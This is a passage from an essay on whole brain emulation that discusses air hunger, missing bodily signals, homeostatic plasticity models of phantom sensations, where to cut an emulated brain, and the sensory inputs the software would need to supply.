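The volunteers could still feel their chests move, but people with injuries at the very top of the spinal cord can't. These injuries also paralyse the diaphragm, so the person needs a ventilator. The damage is close to where a brain-only emulation would stop, and it leaves the brain connected to the body only through the blood and the cranial nerves, including the vagus.

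In one experiment, a ventilator gave breaths at a constant rate to five people with high spinal cord injuries while their carbon dioxide stayed steady above normal. Four of them felt much more air hunger with small breaths than with large ones. They described the feeling in nearly the same terms as the one extra carbon dioxide had caused earlier. Air hunger therefore doesn't require working muscles or sensation from the chest.

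Chest sensation may still contribute to air hunger. Brown, DiMarco and colleagues note in *Respiratory Dysfunction and Management in Spinal Cord Injury* that a steady rise in carbon dioxide causes less breathlessness in people with tetraplegia than in able-bodied people. This could be because they have lost signals from the chest, or because they have adapted to a different level of carbon dioxide.

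### Larger breaths and opioids

Lung movement can relieve air hunger even when it doesn't improve oxygen and carbon dioxide levels in the blood. In one experiment, people held their breath for as long as they could and then took five breaths of a gas with 8.2% oxygen and 7.5% carbon dioxide. Their blood gases did not improve, but they felt enough relief to hold their breath again.

*Air Hunger* also compares how well larger breaths relieve air hunger in different groups when carbon dioxide stays the same. They bring relief to people with high spinal cord injuries, who still receive signals from the lungs but have no feeling in the chest wall. They bring less relief after a heart-lung transplant, which cuts the nerves to the lungs but leaves those to the chest wall. Lung signals therefore seem to matter more than signals from the chest wall, although some nerves grow back into transplanted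 lungs.

Opioids relieve air hunger too. In one experiment, people breathed extra carbon dioxide but couldn't take larger breaths, and an opioid greatly reduced their discomfort. In another study, an opioid didn't change the discomfort of breathing against a resistance. The studies used different drugs and doses, so they aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that opioids affect air hunger more than the sense of effort. An emulation with working opioid receptors might respond to a simulated dose.

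### Carbon dioxide and panic

Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007), in *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, had 64 healthy people inhale gases containing 0%, 9%, 17.5% or 35% carbon dioxide. Neither the participants nor the staff knew which gas each person received. Higher concentrations caused stronger feelings that matched the psychiatric definition of panic, though older people were less sensitive.

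Disabling the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for fear, probably wouldn't prevent this panic. In 2013, three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain felt fear and had panic attacks after inhaling 35% carbon dioxide, so the amygdala isn't needed for panic that starts inside the body.

The amygdala may be able to suppress air hunger. In *Failure to breathe persists without air hunger or alarm following amygdala seizures*, electrical stimulation of the amygdala stopped three people with epilepsy from breathing. They didn't notice, and they felt no urge to breathe even after the stimulation ended. The amygdala also contains cells that sense carbon dioxide directly, although *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress* estimates that they are about ten times less sensitive than those of the retrotrapezoid nucleus. An accurate emulation would therefore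 need a value for carbon dioxide in more than one part of the brain.

### Choosing the blood gases

The emulated chemoreceptors would respond to whatever blood chemistry the software gave them. If researchers tuned each neuron model to recordings from a living brain, the firing rates would already reflect the normal carbon dioxide level, about 40 mmHg, even if no programmer chose that value. An emulation with no body would then have a normal drive to breathe but no signals from lungs.

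| What the software supplies | Drive to breathe | Most likely feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Normal carbon dioxide, simulated lung signals | Normal | Comfortable |
| Normal carbon dioxide, no lung signals | Normal | Air hunger, possibly severe |
| Low carbon dioxide (about 30 mmHg), no lung signals | Weak | Little or no air hunger |
| Zero carbon dioxide | None | No air hunger, but possibly other disturbances |
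| Zero oxygen, simulated carotid bodies | Very strong | Suffocation |

The prediction for normal carbon dioxide without lung signals is the most worrying and one of the least certain. Some of the evidence comes from experiments on cats with disconnected upper brains. A midbrain neuron in these cats was silent while a ventilator inflated the lungs and fired when the ventilator paused. After the researchers cut the vagus nerves, the neuron fired whether or not the lungs were moving. If this neuron carries the signal for air hunger, a brain with no vagal input might feel as if it were permanently holding its breath.

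A human case suggests the same. *Locked-in Guillain-Barré syndrome* (Kumta, Carter and colleagues, 2022) describes a 48-year-old man whose nerve disease paralysed him completely. For 31 days he was conscious but couldn't communicate. His ventilator kept his carbon dioxide normal with small breaths, as is standard, and he later said he had been profoundly breathless throughout. Modest increases in ventilation sometimes relieved the breathlessness, but they would also have lowered his carbon dioxide a little, so the case doesn't show that lung movement alone relieved it.

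But heart-lung transplant recipients don't usually feel that they are suffocating at rest, even before any nerves have grown back. They may get enough feedback from the chest wall, which an emulation with no body would lack. In the 1960s, Abraham Guz and his colleagues in London numbed the vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves of a few healthy volunteers. The volunteers could then hold their breath longer and with less discomfort, which is the opposite of what the cat experiment predicts. The glossopharyngeal nerve carries signals from the carotid bodies, so the block would have weakened the drive to breathe as well as the feedback. An emulation with no input from the body would also lose both, which is some reason for optimism.

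The effect of setting a variable to zero in an emulation depends on the variable. If carbon dioxide is zero, the chemoreceptors should almost stop firing, and with no drive to breathe there should be no air hunger. But no living person has had a carbon dioxide level anywhere near zero. People who overbreathe until their level is low feel light-headed and tingly, and overbreathing can set off seizures in some people with epilepsy. At zero carbon dioxide, an emulation that modelled how acidity affects all its neurons could behave unpredictably.

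An oxygen level of zero would be much worse if the software simulated the carotid bodies, because they would fire as fast as they could. If the software left them out, their fibres would be silent, and the brainstem would receive much the same signal as when oxygen is plentiful. So a programmer who added carotid bodies for realism but carelessly left oxygen at zero could cause a feeling of suffocation that a cruder model would have avoided.

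A constant but slightly low level of carbon dioxide looks like the safest choice for an emulation without lungs. *Air Hunger* points out that nobody can do long studies of people who have low carbon dioxide and barely breathe without a machine that removes the gas from the blood. Some hospital patients are connected to such machines while awake. In *Increasing Sweep Gas Flow Reduces Respiratory Drive and Dyspnea* (2024), median breathlessness among 21 patients with failing hearts fell from 50 to 20 out of 100 when doctors increased the flow of gas through the machine, which removes more carbon dioxide. The physical sensation fell by 50%, but the unpleasantness by only 17%. Every patient received the treatment, so expectation may explain some of the benefit.

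Langer, Santini and colleagues (2016) explain in *“Awake” extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* that, in experiments, removing all the carbon dioxide the body produces can stop breathing altogether. Some patients, however, keep breathing almost as hard as before, possibly because of agitation or irritated receptors in diseased lungs. Of these two causes, only agitation could affect an emulation, which would have no diseased lungs.

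The right constant also depends on the donor. Four ventilator patients were used to a carbon dioxide level of just 27 mmHg. When Banzett's group slowly raised it to 41 over one to three days, the level needed to cause air hunger rose too. An emulation of one of these patients, scanned before the change, might find a normal 40 mmHg very unpleasant at first. It might also adapt more slowly than the patients did, because part of the adjustment in people probably happens in the kidneys, which correct the acidity of the blood.

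Even perfectly simulated body signals might not prevent distress. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* explains that breathlessness depends on what a person expects as well as on signals from the body. Someone who woke up and noticed that their chest wasn't moving might panic even if they felt no air hunger.

### Would a simple model of the blood be enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, point out that relatively simple models can accurately simulate blood oxygenation. They suggest that such a model might be enough to link exertion with the state of the brain, and that equally simple models of nutrients and hormones could produce realistic hunger.

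A model of an emulation's blood gases should start with carbon dioxide rather than oxygen. Langer and colleagues note that low oxygen begins to drive breathing only at about 40 to 50 mmHg, roughly half the normal arterial level, so carbon dioxide provides most of the drive to breathe. A model that tracked oxygen alone would leave the emulation's main chemoreceptors without a realistic signal.

Adding carbon dioxide is easy. Once breathing is steady, a standard formula gives its pressure in the blood:

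carbon dioxide (mmHg) = 0.863 × carbon dioxide produced (ml per minute) ÷ fresh air reaching the air sacs (litres per minute)

A resting adult produces about 200 ml of carbon dioxide a minute. If 4.3 litres of fresh air reach the air sacs each minute, the carbon dioxide pressure there is about 40 mmHg. Even a small error would matter, because a 20% drop in fresh air would raise the pressure from 35 to 44 mmHg, a change that took Banzett's volunteers from comfort to severe air hunger.

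Such precision is needed only if the emulation can't respond to errors. If its breathing commands drive virtual lungs that change the simulated blood, the emulated brainstem will correct a moderate error by breathing more. The software would also have to supply the lung signals. Sandberg and Bostrom mention simulated stretch receptors in the lungs, but treat them as part of the sense of body position. Timing also matters, because a long delay between the lungs and the chemoreceptors can make breathing swing between too much and too little, as it does in some people with heart failure.

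With these additions, their suggestion is reasonable. A few equations could probably prevent most air hunger. But Sandberg and Bostrom consider a body adequate if it lets the emulation function and act, and an emulation could meet that standard while feeling desperately short of breath.

### Heartbeat, hunger and other signals

Air hunger shares brain regions with several other bodily urges. *Brain responses associated with consciousness of breathlessness* lists thirst, hunger, pain and the need to urinate among them. Whether the loss of a signal causes distress seems to depend largely on what its absence normally indicates. The absence of signals from the bladder normally means it is empty, and people with spinal cord injuries who can't feel their bladders don't have a constant urge to urinate.

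People tolerate the loss of signals from the heart well. A transplant cuts all the nerves to the heart, so the new one beats faster than usual at rest and is slow to speed up during exercise. Recipients don't generally complain that their heartbeat is missing, and some can still feel it, perhaps as a thump against the chest wall.

From the 1940s until effective drugs replaced the operation, surgeons often treated stomach ulcers by cutting the vagus nerves near the stomach. This removed most of the nerve signals from the stomach and much of the gut. Some patients had diarrhoea, lost weight or felt full too soon, but most had no lasting distress from the missing signals. Surgeons cut the nerves below the branches to the heart and lungs, so the operation provides little evidence about air hunger.

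In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that adjust the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands slowly die. Patients' hearts no longer race when they are frightened, yet Hugo Critchley and his colleagues found only subtle changes in their emotions. The disease mainly affects outgoing nerves, so patients still receive signals from their organs. The finding is good evidence that a person can have emotions without the usual bodily reactions, but weaker evidence about the effects of losing signals from the organs.

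The loss of blood pressure signals is more dangerous. Sensors in the large arteries fire more when the pressure rises, so the brainstem responds to missing signals as if the pressure had collapsed. People who lose these signals, usually after surgery or radiotherapy on the neck, have surges of very high blood pressure with headaches, sweating and sometimes anxiety. An emulation with no blood vessels couldn't have the surges, but its brainstem might still respond as if its blood pressure had collapsed. Researchers don't know how much of the patients' anxiety comes from this brainstem response and how much from the surge in blood pressure.

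The emulation would include the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain whose sensors partly control thirst and body temperature. As with carbon dioxide, the software would have to supply a value for what these cells sense. A temperature of zero could make the emulation feel dangerously cold.

A missing hormone can have similar effects. Fat cells release leptin, and the brain treats a very low level as a sign of starvation. A few children are born unable to make leptin, and they are ravenously hungry however much they eat. Leptin injections greatly reduce their hunger. An emulation with its leptin set to zero could be just as hungry, and a virtual meal wouldn't help unless the software also raised the leptin level.

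Zanichelli and colleagues set out the view that the body's chemistry affects experience so constantly that a faithful emulation might need an accurate copy of the original body. The transplant and ulcer patients suggest that comfort requires much less. Holding the main hormones, temperature and blood salts at normal values would probably prevent the worst problems, though an emulation whose hormones never changed might feel unlike its donor. Its hunger wouldn't rise before a meal, and it might not get sleepy at night in the usual way.

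## Computer models of networks that lose their input

Normal values for hormones, temperature and blood gases might keep an emulation comfortable at first, but its neurons could slowly change in response to the signals that were still missing. When researchers simulated such changes in small networks, several networks became active without any input, and in some the activity resembled what the missing signals used to cause.

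### A worked example of homeostatic plasticity

A neuron that receives too little input for a long time becomes more sensitive, which brings its average activity back towards the usual level. Its excitatory synapses strengthen, its inhibitory synapses weaken, and the ion channels in its membrane change. A simple formula captures the main effect:

r = g(x + n)

Here r is the neuron's firing rate, x is the signal from the body, n is background input from elsewhere in the brain, and g is the gain, or sensitivity. Suppose x is normally 8, n is 2 and g is 1.

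1. With the body attached, r = 1 × (8 + 2) = 10.
2. When the body's signal stops, r = 1 × (0 + 2) = 2.
3. To bring r back to 10, the gain must satisfy g × (0 + 2) = 10, so g = 5.

The neuron's average rate is now normal, but all of its activity comes from the background. The higher gain also multiplies random fluctuations by five. When the background varies between 1 and 3, the firing rate now varies between 5 and 15, instead of between 9 and 11 as before. The signal that reaches neurons further along the pathway contains nothing to show that these swings didn't start in the body.

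The result depends on how much background input there is. With none, the neuron would stay silent at any gain. After a partial loss of input, the gain has to rise less, to about 1.7 if x falls only to 4.

### Phantom sounds

Tinnitus, a ringing or hissing with no outside source, often accompanies hearing loss. In *Development of tinnitus-related neuronal hyperactivity through homeostatic plasticity after hearing loss*, Schaette and Kempter (2006) modelled the auditory nerve and a neuron in the cochlear nucleus, the first relay for sound in the brainstem. The nerve fired at 50 impulses per second in silence and at up to 250 in loud noise. The neuron's gain could rise to three times its normal value to keep its average firing rate steady.

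Different kinds of ear damage had different effects. Outer hair cells in the ear amplify faint sounds. When the model lost two thirds of them, many sounds became too quiet to excite the nerve, which then spent half its time firing at the rate it has in silence, up from a twentieth. The neuron's average firing rate fell from 130 to 92. A gain of 1.54 restored the average but also raised the rate in silence from 50 to 76. Schaette and Kempter interpret this increase as a possible basis for tinnitus.

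Inner hair cells pass sound signals to the auditory nerve. In the model, losing 30% of them reduced all the nerve's firing in proportion, including its firing in silence. A gain of 1.43 in the neuron receiving the nerve's signals restored normal activity without creating phantom activity. Phantom activity appeared only when the neuron also received steady input from outside the hearing system, such as touch signals, because the higher gain amplified that input too.

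A bodiless emulation is most like the model when the nerve sends nothing. After several days, the gain reaches its limit of three. If the neuron still receives a steady outside input of 50 impulses per second, the model's equations give a firing rate of about 96 impulses per second, nearly twice the normal rate in silence. Without that input, the neuron does not fire. Many neurons in an emulated brain would receive signals from other parts of the brain, so they would still have input to amplify.

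The evidence from animals is mixed. Neurons in the cochlear nucleus are no more active than usual two days after loud noise damages the ear, but they are fully overactive by five days, which fits a slow adjustment. But *Non-Monotonic Relation between Noise Exposure Severity and Neuronal Hyperactivity* reports that noise at 100 decibels raised spontaneous firing in the midbrain more than noise at 105 decibels, although the louder noise caused more hearing loss. The team's earlier models had predicted the opposite. Their later modelling suggests that central neurons become overactive after losing input from nerve fibres that rarely fire when there is no sound, but can become quieter after losing input from fibres that fire constantly. The effect of a missing body could likewise depend on which nerve fibres no longer provide input.

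The model also predicts patient data fairly well. In *Predicting Tinnitus Pitch from Patients' Audiograms with a Computational Model*, Schaette and Kempter used the hearing tests of 24 men with noise damage to predict the pitch of their tinnitus. The predictions correlated with the pitch the men reported (0.49), and the typical error was 0.6 octaves, about as large as the uncertainty in measuring tinnitus pitch. Without homeostatic plasticity, the predictions were about one and a half octaves too low. But all 24 men had tinnitus, so the test couldn't show whether the model can predict who will develop it.

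The most relevant test for an emulation was done in healthy people, because their nerves are intact. In *Reversible Induction of Phantom Auditory Sensations through Simulated Unilateral Hearing Loss*, Schaette, Turtle and Munro (2012) asked 18 volunteers to wear an earplug in one ear for a week. Fourteen heard phantom sounds, mostly high-pitched, in the range the plugs blocked best. The sounds usually stopped the day the plugs came out, and nobody heard them a week later.

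This suggests that losing input can cause a phantom without any injury. But the researchers had told the volunteers that they might hear phantom sounds, and the study had no comparison group. People in soundproof rooms can also hear such sounds within minutes, which is too fast for homeostatic plasticity. Some of the volunteers may have noticed faint activity that everyday noise usually masks.

In *Stochastic Resonance Controlled Upregulation of Internal Noise after Hearing Loss* (2016), Krauss, Tziridis and colleagues propose a different cause. They suggest that the hearing system turns up its internal noise after hearing loss. A little random noise can push a weak signal over a neuron's threshold, an effect called stochastic resonance. In the worked example, n would rise instead of g. Noise helps only if there is a weak signal to detect, so it is unclear what this mechanism would do in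 an emulation that received no signals.

### Phantom images

In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people who have lost some or all of their sight see vivid images of objects, people or whole scenes, and generally realise that the images aren't real. About 11% to 15% of people with impaired vision have hallucinations this complex. About half see simpler things, such as flashes and dots.

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013), in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*, simulated the condition with a deep Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to generate images like the ones it has received. Each unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its input and on a number called its bias. The researchers trained one network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They then froze the connections and let only the biases change:

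change in bias = adaptation rate × (usual activity − current activity)

When the input went blank, the units became quiet and their biases began to rise. After a while, patterns representing digits suddenly appeared in the network's internal activity, and the average activity quickly recovered. Each unit had adjusted only its own bias, so the digits must have come from the connections formed during training. An emulation's phantoms might likewise be detailed and familiar.

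The same adjustment can be useful. When Reichert and colleagues blacked out 65% of the pixels in each image, the network at first recognised the images badly, but the bias changes brought its performance close to normal. Problems arose when too little real information was left to recover.

The network hallucinated even when it still received some input. When it received one unchanging digit, it represented that digit correctly at first but later began to represent others. The units for the other digits had been unusually quiet, so they had become more excitable. A crude virtual body could have a similar effect. If it always sat in the same chair, it would send plenty of signals about the seat but almost none of the signals produced by walking or eating, and the neurons for the missing sensations might become overactive.

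Replacing the missing input with random noise didn't help either. When a random 10% of the pixels were white, hallucinations began after less adaptation than with a blank input.

Giving incoming signals slightly more weight did stop the hallucinations and made the network represent the real image again. Letting the connections keep changing also stopped them, because the network learned to represent a blank input and lost the ability to hallucinate. An emulation that could learn might therefore get used to having no body, although this network was far simpler than a brain.

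Reichert and colleagues compared their results with published case reports rather than with measurements from individual patients. Some people who suddenly lose their sight have no hallucinations for hours or days, which matches the network's quiet period. Blanking half of the image produced hallucinations only in that half, as some patients report. The model doesn't establish why most people with poor sight never have complex hallucinations, but one possibility is that people's neurons differ in how far they can adapt.

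### Phantom limbs in simulated body maps

In *A neural network model of phantom limbs*, Spitzer, Böhler and colleagues (1995) used a self-organising map, which is a sheet of model neurons. After each input, learning tunes the neuron that responded most strongly, along with its neighbours, more closely to that input. As a result, similar inputs come to activate nearby neurons.

Their map had 100 neurons, and its inputs were letters of the alphabet instead of touches on the skin. To imitate an amputation, they removed all the letters that one quarter of the map represented. Without noise in the inputs, that quarter remained largely unused. When they added random noise to the remaining letters, those represented in nearby parts of the map began to activate it.

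Spitzer and colleagues compared the noise to the random firing of an amputee's ganglia. They thought people with spinal cord injuries rarely have phantoms because the injury blocks this firing. But phantoms are common after such injuries, and Melzack's *Phantom limbs and the concept of a neuromatrix* (1990) reports that they are common even when the break in the cord is complete. Scans of people before and after amputation have also shown no large-scale takeover of the hand's area in the brain.

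The team found some support for one of the model's predictions. Heavy noise sometimes made a letter activate the wrong neuron even in the intact part of the map, so they looked for patients who felt a touch in the wrong part of their remaining body. They found two in a monograph from 1951. Two old cases are weak support, particularly since referred sensations have several possible causes.

*Mathematical and Computational Models for Pain*, a 2021 review, describes a later model by Boström and colleagues (2014). They simulated a hand with separate channels for touch and pain, adjustable gates that let some signals through, and a self-organising map. They then removed the middle finger. In one version, they also made spontaneous activity in the missing finger's pain channels five times stronger and five times more frequent.

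That version had both features that rival groups have linked to phantom pain. The areas for the neighbouring fingers moved closer together, as in Flor's studies, and the missing finger's area was more active during phantom movements, as in Makin's. The model therefore demonstrates that the two findings can have the same cause.

The model by Boström's team explains much less about why people have phantom pain. The team assumed the extra firing instead of deriving it, and treated activity in the pain channels as a measure of pain. The model also predicts that people with phantom pain have fewer painless phantom sensations, but Limakatso and colleagues found that painless phantoms were associated with a higher risk of pain. The 2021 review criticises the model for locating the source of the pain in the cut nerves, but the nerve-block trials make that assumption reasonable for many amputees.

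*The Gate Theory of Pain Revisited* describes another simulation, in which all touch and pain inputs to a spinal circuit were set to zero and weak signals were later added to imitate a neuroma. Depending on the settings the circuit had ended up with, its output neuron could send a "pain" signal even with no input. This could matter in a brain-only emulation for the similar circuit that serves the face.

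The 2026 model by Tucciarelli and colleagues covers people born without a hand. The team weakened the hand's connections but did not set them to zero, because nerves that would have served the hand still grow into the end of the arm. Their results therefore concern a body map that develops with weak input rather than an adult brain that suddenly receives none.

### Predictions without a body

Some recent theories of phantom pain assume that the brain constantly predicts its input and responds to the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and the actual signal. *Pain and Reorganization after Amputation* applies this idea to the missing hand, much as the mismatch theory does, but adds that a touch elsewhere on the body can also cause an error by activating the brain's hand area.

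*Effects of neuromodulation techniques on pain and depression*, a review from October 2025, adds that the brain may respond to the error by becoming more sensitive, which would keep the pain going. *Contributions of neuroimaging in central poststroke pain* gives a similar explanation for pain after a stroke has cut off signals from the thalamus. These are verbal theories, not simulations, and it is hard to get a definite forecast from them. A standard formula for combining a prediction with a signal shows why:

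estimate = (a × prediction + b × signal) ÷ (a + b)

The weights a and b represent how reliable the brain considers each source. Suppose an emulated brain predicts a value of 10 from its hand and receives 0. If the weights are equal, the estimate is 5 and a large error persists. If the brain learns to disregard the silent channel, b falls to zero and the estimate is 10. The emulation would then feel a vivid hand, and the error would no longer have any influence. The theory could therefore predict either lasting distress or a comfortable phantom, depending on how the weights change.

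### From phantom activity to pain

Activity in a unit labelled "pain" is not evidence that anything feels pain, because Boström's team could have renamed their pain channels "warmth" without changing any calculations. In a person, activity in pain pathways also captures attention, causes fear and makes the person try to escape. None of these models includes such effects, but a full brain emulation would, so overactive pain circuits would be much more worrying there.

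Homeostatic plasticity might also affect touch more than pain. Neurons that respond only to damage are usually almost silent, so they have little input to lose. In the worked example, such a neuron might receive a body signal that averages 0.1 and a background input of 2. When the signal stops, a gain of 1.05 restores its usual rate, compared with 5 for the first neuron. If this is right, an emulation would be more likely to feel tingling or pressure than pain.

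However, many neurons in the pain pathways also respond to touch, and they would lose much more of their input. Boström's model can't show how much this matters, because the team lowered the gates for touch and pain by the same amount instead of working out how far each would adjust.

### Switching plasticity on or off

Developers could choose any of the grades of plasticity that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, including none.

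With all long-term plasticity off, the gain in the worked example stays at 1 and the neuron keeps firing at 2, however long the emulation runs. But the emulation couldn't form lasting memories. It would remember its donor's life and could probably follow a conversation, but it wouldn't remember that conversation the next day. It also couldn't learn to control a new body, the way Ian Waterman learned to control his limbs by sight.

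Fixed connections also wouldn't prevent problems that arise without rewiring, such as air hunger or the phantom arms people feel under a nerve block.

With plasticity on, the emulation could both adapt and become oversensitive. One option is to keep learning on and turn off only homeostatic plasticity. This is easy in a model like Reichert's, where learning changes the connections and homeostasis changes the biases. In a brain, though, homeostatic plasticity helps keep learning stable. When neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, they excite each other more, which strengthens the connections further. If nothing counteracted this, activity could spread out of control, perhaps as it does in a seizure.

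Limiting the gain would be less drastic. In the worked example, a limit of 1.5 would hold the neuron's rate at 3 and leave learning elsewhere unaffected. Developers could also monitor the gains and pause the emulation if they rose too far. Neither measure would help if the harmful change was in the connections themselves.

### How long the drift takes

In living brains, homeostatic plasticity usually takes hours to days. The table compares this with how quickly phantoms and related changes appear. The figures for hearing and vision come from studies cited by Schaette and Kempter, Schaette and colleagues, and Reichert and colleagues.

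| Change after losing input | Time |
|---|---|
| Phantom sounds in a soundproof room | Several minutes |
| Phantom arm under a nerve block | 10 to 30 minutes |
| First hallucinations after sudden loss of sight | Hours to days |
| Altered synapses in the brainstem of animals with one ear plugged | Within 24 hours |
| Overactive neurons in the visual cortex of young rats deprived of vision | Within 2 days |
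| Overactive brainstem neurons in animals after noise damage | Between 2 and 5 days |
| Pain below a spinal cord injury | Usually months |

The fastest changes probably depend on connections that already exist. Pain that begins months after a spinal injury suggests a slower process, such as the growth of new connections or continuing damage. The changes in the plugged-ear animals and the young rats were reversible, but they followed short periods without input. Nobody knows whether an adult brain could recover as well after months without any signals from the body.

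An emulation's speed would also matter. At 100 times the speed of a living brain, two to five days of adjustment would take about 29 to 72 minutes, so an emulation left unattended for an hour could change considerably. At 1/120th of real speed, the rate of the Fudan simulation, a week of computing covers only 84 minutes of brain activity. Developers could watch such a slow emulation for the whole week and see no sign of trouble because most homeostatic changes would begin much later.

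## Where to cut a brain emulation and which signals to supply

How far an emulation's neurons drift depends on the signals they receive. Those signals depend on where its developers put the boundary and what they have the software send across it.

### Six possible cuts

The table compares six boundaries, from the skin to the cortex. Each emulation includes everything on the brain's side of the cut. The generators are the possible sources of pain suggested by studies of amputation and spinal injury.

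| Cut | Generators kept | Generators left out | Nearest human condition | Fibres the software must drive | Learned function lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory endings | Nerves, ganglia, dorsal horn, brain | Only damaged or inflamed tissue | Skin numbed with anaesthetic cream | Every sensory fibre, at its tip | Almost none |
| Outer side of the dorsal root ganglia | Ganglia, dorsal horn, brain | Neuromas | Nerve block close to the spine | Outer branches of the ganglion cells | Almost none |
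| Dorsal roots | Dorsal horn, brain | Neuromas, ganglia | Torn nerve roots, without the tearing | Inner branches of the ganglion cells | Almost none |
| Top of the spinal cord | Brainstem relay for facial pain, thalamus, cortex | Neuromas, ganglia, dorsal horn | Spinal cord injury high in the neck | Tracts rising through the cord, and the nerves of the head | Reflexes, stepping, and anything else the cord has learned |
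| Thalamus | Thalamus, cortex | All of those, and the brainstem | Stroke that severs the sensory pathways in the brainstem | Everything the thalamus and cortex receive from below, including signals that keep the brain awake | Also breathing control and the cerebellum's fine timing of movement |
| Cortex | Cortex | Everything below it | Hemispherotomy | Fibres from the thalamus and brainstem to the cortex | Also habits that depend on deeper structures |

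A cut nearer the cortex leaves out more of the possible generators, but makes the right input signals harder to produce. A fibre in a dorsal root carries signals from one patch of skin or one muscle, so a simple model of a receptor can set its firing rate. Many fibres at the top of the cord carry combined inputs that the cord has already amplified or suppressed, so the software would have to imitate the cord to drive them properly. Researchers also know much less about how these fibres behave in a healthy, awake person.

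The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, an essay on why brain models need bodies, suggests dividing models at bottlenecks, where many circuits converge on one type of cell. Its examples are retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, and motor neurons, which send the final commands to the muscles. Most of the body's motor neurons are in the spinal cord, so a cut at the nerve roots follows this advice, unlike a cut at the top of the cord.

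Cutting at the thalamus or cortex would remove the brainstem circuits that seem to produce air hunger, but also those that keep the brain awake.

Readers can't tell from the label "whole brain emulation" which of these cuts a developer has made. Zanichelli and colleagues apply it to any model with at least 90% of the brain's neurons. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues estimated that the cortex and cerebellum contain about 99% of those neurons. A model could therefore leave out the brainstem, hypothalamus and thalamus and still meet the 90% threshold.

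### Whether to include the spinal cord

Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an emulation of the brain alone would lose much of a person's learned body control, because spinal neurons also learn and the circuits for standing and stepping are too flexible to be hardwired. One remedy would be to scan a single spinal cord and attach a copy to every emulated brain. They estimate that the brain might need months of its own time to adapt to this generic cord, as in rehabilitation after an injury, and that the simulated body would be essentially paralysed until then. They don't think this would threaten personal identity, since people with spinal injuries remain themselves, but it would make the emulation much less useful.

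Copying the donor's own spinal cord would add little work. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that it weighs 2.5% as much as the brain and has 13.5 million neurons. The neuron estimate is probably too low, because Bahney and von Bartheld counted roughly 200 million in 2018, but even that is only about 0.2% of the number in the brain.

The main argument against including the spinal cord is that its dorsal horn seems to generate much of the pain after nerve roots tear. An emulation wouldn't have that damage, but its dorsal horn could still become overactive if it received no signals from the roots. For a donor with healthy nerves, the dorsal roots therefore look like the best place to cut if the software can supply them with realistic signals. If it can't, cutting at the top of the cord is probably safer, even though the emulation would have to relearn how to move.

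Where to cut matters more if the donor is an amputee. An emulation that extends to the sensory endings would copy the neuromas and the firing ganglia, and probably the phantom limb pain with them.

### How good the body has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which lets the emulation function and act, from a convincing one, which feels almost or exactly like the original. They think an early emulation needs only an adequate body, so they don't expect the body to be a major bottleneck. By their estimate, simulating all 600 or so muscles would take about a hundred trillion calculations a second, far fewer than the brain would need. But they expect a new emulation to need time and effort to learn to use an unfamiliar body, because even standing depends on a close interplay between mechanics and nerve signals.

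Sandberg and Bostrom's requirements also depend on how long the emulation runs. In the short term, it needs a body and a world only if the brain model can't keep working without them. Over longer periods they matter more, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop problems with thinking and perception within days. They add that long-term mental well-being might require convincing surroundings, since merely adequate ones would probably feel confining. This concern applies at least as strongly to the body, because constant air hunger is harder to bear than dull surroundings.

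Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments for and against copying the original body closely. One argument for it is that the effects of deprivation suggest a brain needs continuous interaction with a body to stay stable. Another is that motor skills are tuned to the length and weight of a person's limbs and the properties of their muscles, so a pianist might be unable to play with someone else's arms. A third is that hormones and other chemicals from the body constantly affect mood and drives.

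The counterargument is that identity depends mainly on memories and personality, which the brain stores. People lose limbs and organs, or receive cochlear implants, without becoming someone else. The brain's orderly maps of the body also give engineers a clear place to connect artificial inputs. On this view, a generic body is enough if the emulation can adapt to it.

The case against is fairly convincing about identity but has little bearing on comfort, since an amputee is still the same person and may be in severe pain. People who lose a body part also keep the rest of their body while they adjust, whereas an emulation would replace its whole body at once.

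### How many signals

We can estimate the number of signals to supply from counts of nerve fibres and their firing rates at rest. In 1903 Charles Ingbert counted about 654,000 myelinated fibres (those with an insulating sheath) in the dorsal roots on one side of a man's body. Jonas and colleagues (1992) found an average of about 1.16 million fibres in each optic nerve. The usual figure for the human vagus, from Hoffman and Schnitzlein (1961), is about 100,000 fibres per nerve. Work on cats suggests that up to 80% of these are sensory. The vestibular nerve, which carries balance signals from the inner ear, has roughly 18,000 fibres on each side.

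Resting rates are less certain. In relaxed human muscles, some stretch sensors fire about ten times a second and others are silent. Goldberg and Fernández (1971) found that vestibular nerve fibres in motionless squirrel monkeys averaged about 90 impulses a second. The other rates in the table are rough assumptions, as is the number of unmyelinated root fibres, which Ingbert didn't count.

| Nerves, both sides | Sensory fibres | Impulses per fibre per second | Total impulses per second |
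|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves | 2.3 million | 10 | 23 million |
| Dorsal roots, myelinated fibres | 1.3 million | 5 | 6.5 million |
| Dorsal roots, unmyelinated fibres | 2.6 million | 0.2 | 0.5 million |
| Vestibular nerves | 36,000 | 90 | 3.2 million |
| Vagus nerves | 160,000 | 2 | 0.3 million |

The total is about 34 million impulses a second, though this could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. Hearing, smell, taste and sensation from the face would add more. This is still a small load, because the emulation would have to compute about 2,500 times as many impulses internally even if the brain's 86 billion neurons each fired only once a second.

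The vagus accounts for only about 1% of the total, although it carries the lung signals that help prevent air hunger. The signals that matter most for comfort may therefore be among those that take the least computation to supply. Choosing the right pattern for each fibre is much harder than producing enough impulses.

### When silence is abnormal

The simplest policy is to send no signals. This is close to normal for pain fibres, which hardly fire in healthy tissue. Recordings from human skin nerves suggest that heat starts to hurt when these fibres average around one impulse a second or less. Kleggetveit and colleagues (2012) found more spontaneous firing in the pain fibres of people with painful nerve disease than in those of people whose nerve disease was painless. Many touch fibres are also silent when nothing is moving against the skin.

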